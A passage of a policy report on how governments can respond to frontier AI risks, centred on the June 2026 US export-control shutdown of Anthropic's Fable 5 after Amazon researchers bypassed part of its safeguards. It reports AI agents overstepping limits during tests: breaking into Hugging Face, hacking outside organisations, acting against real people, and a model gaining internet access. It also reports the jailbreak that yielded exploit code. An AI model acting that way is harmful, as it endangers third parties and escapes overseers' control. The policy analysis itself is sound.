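Waiting until the launch would remove the argument about research, but customers would already have the model. The Commission could then request a withdrawal, though it could not easily require a specific repair, because that power depends on an evaluation that the developer has refused. A fine would take longer. Even if the Commission sent its preliminary findings on 1 April, it could not decide on a fine before the last third of April, and a wait of two years is more likely.

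The other governments would have less to work with:

| Place | Who can act | Response to the refusal | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI and ministers | Ask again, or warn the public | At once, but compulsion needs a new law |
| United States | CAISI | Ask again, or pass the warning to other departments, which might try export controls | At once, but CAISI cannot compel a test |
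| European Union | The Commission, through the AI Office | Demand access; keep the model off the market; fine up to 3% of turnover | Days or weeks for an interim order; probably years for a fine |
| California | Attorney general | Sue if the refusal breaks the developer's own safety framework | After the breach, at the speed of the courts |
| New York | Attorney general | Sue if the developer has broken its duties to publish and report | After the breach, at the speed of the courts |
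| South Korea | Science ministry | Demand records, inspect premises and order a correction; fine up to 30 million won | Orders possibly within weeks; fines only once the grace period ends |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Refuse to register a public chatbot | Before launch |

The American row might look very different if one of the federal bills before Congress had become law by then. The Chinese row is somewhat artificial, because leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in China. A Chinese developer in the same position could not legally open its service to the public.

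Even a successful European order would apply only to Europe. The developer could launch elsewhere on 1 April, and an attacker in another country could use the model against a hospital in Lyon. But the developer would lose its European customers for as long as it refused the test. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, that loss would probably be a stronger reason to let the evaluators in than a fine it might pay in 2029.

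## Can the capacity be used in a fast-moving emergency?

When a developer refuses a test before launch, officials at least have until the launch date to act. In June 2026 the US government didn't have that time, because the flaw that worried it came to light two days after Anthropic had released a model to the public. A little over a day later, the company switched the model off worldwide. The episode is the best evidence so far on whether officials use the expertise they have built up in urgent decisions.

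### Six steps from alarm to all-clear

In an emergency, officials have to notice the danger, assess it, decide on a response, order it, coordinate with everyone affected and, once the danger has passed, stand down. The table shows who could take each step in December 2026. It gives the actual time where there is a precedent; the other times are estimates.

| Step | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
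|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, when developers or victims tell them | CAISI, under voluntary agreements; California requires a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | AI Office; developers must report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Assess | AISI, by agreement; it published findings on Mythos in six days | CAISI by agreement, or the NSA under Executive Order 14409; days for a narrow check, up to 30 days for a review | AI Office, with a legal right to documents and access; days or weeks |
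| Decide | Ministers; possibly the same day | White House and Commerce Secretary; about a day in June 2026 | The Commission; no precedent |
| Order | No power specific to AI models | Commerce Department, under export-control law; hours, on doubtful authority | The Commission, by interim order; days or weeks, for the EU market only |
| Coordinate | Cabinet Office, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre; hours | National Cyber Director and Treasury; hours at home, no settled procedure abroad | AI Office and the AI Board of member states; days |
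| Stand down | AISI can retest a repair if the developer agrees | Commerce withdraws its order; 18 days in June 2026 | The Commission, or a court; no precedent |

Britain has good people for the second step but almost nothing for the fourth. The closest it has is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse a week after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers might try using the Act if an AI system were already shutting down hospitals, but it would be much harder to use in response to a worrying test result, because the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. British regulations would also be hard to enforce against a model that runs on servers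 in Virginia.

The Commission has the clearest legal power over a model, but its enforcement powers did not begin until August, so it could not have used them in June. The United States had no statute on AI models, but it acted within hours by using a law written for other purposes.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around part of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

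Anthropic described what it received and did in two 2026 posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and *Redeploying Fable 5*. Information about the private talks comes mainly from people on both sides who spoke to Herrera and Nolan for *The week that changed AI* (2026) and to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). All times are US Eastern.

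| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the flaw on a White House call about something else, then tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies also call officials |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
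| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| Sunday 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| Tuesday 16 June | The talks reach an impasse |
| Friday 26 June | Commerce lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| Tuesday 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

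The government learned of the flaw partly by luck. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about it, but officials heard because Jassy happened to have a call booked. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday morning. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Someone familiar with the company's side told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came with no prior warning that the government saw a national security threat. If the administration official is right, Anthropic turned down a chance to act voluntarily, which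 makes the order easier to defend.

The decision reached the top of the government very quickly. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that the president agreed with the concerns. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, an under secretary of commerce and several White House aides among the officials who took part. Nobody on that list worked for CAISI, though it may be incomplete.

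### A licence requirement sent by private letter

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy obtained by Bloomberg. The letter did not formally order the company to withdraw anything.

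The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls exports through published rules and lists of goods. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers.

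The letter to Anthropic had a much wider effect, through four steps:

1. Commerce treated giving someone access to the models as an export.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
3. Anthropic therefore needed a licence for every foreign user anywhere, including its own foreign employees.
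4. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off everybody.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used that power. The second is a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

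The weakest part of the case is its first step, which treats remote access as an export. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and companies have relied on them since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

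Commerce might answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to something like the original code.

The order's breadth is a separate problem, because a regulation about Chinese or Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian lawyer or a British bank. Four members of the House, two from each party, also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

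Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and thinks the framework is at least plausible on its face. Model weights are clearly technology, and the definition might also cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for attacking a network. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach only employees. A control on dangerous answers would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the safeguards were too weak to block such answers, and the two sides disputed whether they were.

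No court has settled any of this, so the government can try the same action again. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

A power of doubtful legality can still work in an emergency, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before disputing the order, as Anthropic did. But export control is a poor substitute for a power to withdraw a model, because a developer that could verify nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. The order also applied for two weeks to Anthropic's foreign staff, who may have included some of the people best placed to repair the flaw. Commerce exempted those employees for Mythos 5 on 26 June.

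### Did anyone ask the testers?

The government may have acted within a day because security agencies had been studying these models for months, or because it skipped the assessment.

Government testers had seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic states that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release. These claims all come from Anthropic or sources close to it, and they are consistent with the company's later account of CAISI's work.

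On 12 June, the government most needed to establish whether the flaw gave attackers anything new. Testers can check this by giving the same task to models that are already available. Anthropic later did so with eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

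CAISI could probably have run a rough version of that comparison within a day. A result like Anthropic's would have shown Lutnick that the flaw itself was no reason to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5. Officials could still have worried about what a better attack might get a model as capable as Fable 5 to do, and one told Axios that other models were not a threat because none reached the level of Mythos.

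The best argument that the decision was informed rests on earlier events much more than on the flaw. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get the earlier Mythos model. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

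That history fits the letter's stated concern about foreign military intelligence far better than Amazon's discovery does. Officials may have been acting on intelligence that outsiders cannot see, and Jassy's call may have prompted them to act when they did. But the history does not explain the scope of the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had already cut off the Korean firm quickly when the government asked. Concern about who had Mythos also gave little reason to take away Fable 5, which had the safeguards.

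Evidence from inside the government also points to haste. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites people familiar with the decision, who said that personal clashes and an effort to catch up with the technology had led officials to choose a blunt measure. Anthropic made matters worse by enlisting a security expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". If the government had trusted its own institute's judgement, it would not have needed to care about an outside expert's politics.

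Most of CAISI's recorded involvement came after the order. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak to leave in place. The two judgements could both be right, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness. CAISI has not published its own account, and officials had told it that month to pause its public reports.

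On 18 June, the four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask what lay behind the order. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations, the names of the agencies and outside testers that took part, and the results for any other models Commerce had judged by the same standard. Full answers would show which reading is right. The second is more likely on the public evidence. The government had the expertise but seems to have used it to get out of the decision rather than to make it.

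### Eighteen days to stand down

Commerce imposed the controls in an afternoon but took 18 days to lift them, partly because nobody had defined what would count as fixed. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can offer that. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes an Anthropic defence that withstood more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, but attackers still found narrower ways through. An experienced tester could have told the negotiators on the first day that their demand was impossible to meet.

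More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. The government first eased them on 26 June. In the second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, writing that the company had made "significant progress" and that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the model, since Commerce could vet a short list of defenders but not the general public.

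Meanwhile Anthropic trained an extra classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In more than 99 per cent of cases, it stops the technique Amazon found. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Fable 5 then passes these to an older model. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

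The third letter came with conditions. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented Legion LegalTech, so it has a side in the dispute, but the omissions are clear, and they mean Anthropic could face the controls again without knowing what would trigger them.

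Coordination with allies went worst. The original ban cut off cyber defenders in friendly countries from the tool they were using to find flaws in their own systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the partners approved on 26 June were all American. When Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating over Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Britain lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though AISI staff had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

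Anthropic has since proposed a way to make the next assessment faster. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

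By Anthropic's account, the June flaw would score very low on the first point and low on the second. With a scale like this, officials could have debated the scores instead of each other's motives. The companies whose products it grades should not write it alone, and CAISI is the obvious body to test whether the scores match what attackers can do. The scale would also need to include a government response for each level, which the companies cannot decide.

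In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent and fair process. In an August letter, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a "clear public framework" (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

On the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though it had received no order. It had shown the government the model's abilities before launch. In a statement that Mayer Brown quotes, OpenAI described the restriction as a "short-term step" towards a wider release in the coming weeks.

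It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners who got early access. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their names with officials, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them government-approved. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* described a government decision to restrict access.

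The limited release lasted 13 days, until the public launch on 9 July. It did much less damage than the Fable 5 shutdown, because customers had not yet built anything on the model and could keep using the previous one. Officials also had time to examine the model before millions of people were using it. A staged launch is clearly better than a recall when the danger is uncertain.

Unlike the June order, the private request came without a letter, so there was nothing to challenge in court, no list of conditions and no formal end to the restriction. Spencer Fane expected staged access to become normal. If it does, the public will need a way to tell a careful pause from a favour or a punishment, and private requests don't provide one.

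### Accidents that the companies saw first

The flaw in Fable 5 concerned what a customer might do with a finished model. In the accidents later that summer, models caused the damage themselves while still being tested, and people found out in a very different order.

| Incident | Who could see it first | When and how governments or the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during tests of an unreleased model | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Late July, when OpenAI disclosed it |
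| Anthropic's models hack three outside organisations during tests | Anthropic and the victims | 31 July, when Anthropic disclosed it |
| AI agents in an AISI cyber evaluation act against real people | AISI | August, when AISI reported it |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | OpenAI | OpenAI paused work on 20 September |
| Attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions | The department | 27 November; the Prime Minister announced reviews of government defences three days later |

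Government officials watching the Hugging Face break-in would have seen an intrusion with no obvious culprit. Only OpenAI had the logs that tied it to a test. Until a developer checks its own records and decides to disclose what it finds, officials can mistake an accident for an attack by a criminal or a foreign state. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information more than three weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, far too late to stop an agent that is still active.

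Government technical staff are therefore of little use in the first hour of such an accident unless they are inside the company, so the developer has to stop the agent. OpenAI has improved at this. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after the research model got online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is faster than any government could do it from outside.

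But being able to stop quickly does not help if nobody decides to stop. OpenAI decided for itself that the September incident justified stopping, and for how long. It had good reasons to be cautious so soon after Hugging Face. A company in a close race, with a less visible accident, might choose differently. An institute could help most by agreeing with developers in advance on what triggers a halt, being notified when one happens, and checking the fix before work restarts. CAISI's newer guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation is a start, although developers do not have to follow it.

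AISI's own accident, which led it to pause its riskiest evaluations, is a reason to doubt that governments would handle this better. Its staff did have an advantage over the Commission because they knew at once whose agents were involved.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions called for yet another set of skills. The government was the victim, so it did not have to wait for a company to disclose the attack. AISI's knowledge of models would have mattered less that day than the work of engineers who could find and close the entry point, which the National Cyber Security Centre leads on. Afterwards, AISI can tell ministers whether a current model could carry out a similar attack alone, and so how soon to expect the next.

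### What a delay costs

Slow procedures do more harm the faster models improve. In a November 2026 post on AI research abilities, METR found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and counts a model as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, the length will grow about tenfold in a year.

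| Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 18 days, the June shutdown | 1.1 times |
| 30 days, the longest review under Executive Order 14409 | 1.2 times |
| 180 days, until the FRONTIER Act's main rules | 3.1 times |
| 18 months, until most of the SAFE AI Act draft would start | 32 times |

Using its newer tasks, METR estimated that the best public models could do work that takes a person up to 27 hours. After a 30-day review the figure would be about 33 hours, so tests adequate at the start would still be roughly adequate at the end. After 18 months it would be 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work, so an institute that designed its tests on the day the law passed would need entirely new ones before it could use its powers.

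The calculation assumes that the trend will continue, which it may not. If the doubling time were seven months, growth over 18 months would be about sixfold rather than 32-fold. METR's tasks are also mostly software, and a model that can work for twice as long is not twice as dangerous. Even so, measured capabilities would change little during a one-month review, while a year and a half is long enough for the problem to change completely.

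The Congressional Research Service warned that the 30-day review window might be too short to identify the risks. Fable 5 had thousands of hours of testing before its launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a new flaw within two days of the launch. No plausible review period would catch every such flaw, so a government also needs people who can assess one on the day it appears.

Using this capacity on 12 June would have required a tester in the room between 1 p.m. and 5:21 p.m. CAISI already had the staff and was in the same department as Lutnick, who signed the letter. He could have asked them to compare Fable 5 with three or four other models before he sent it. If the danger had seemed too great to wait, he could have sent the letter first and had their answer by Saturday night.
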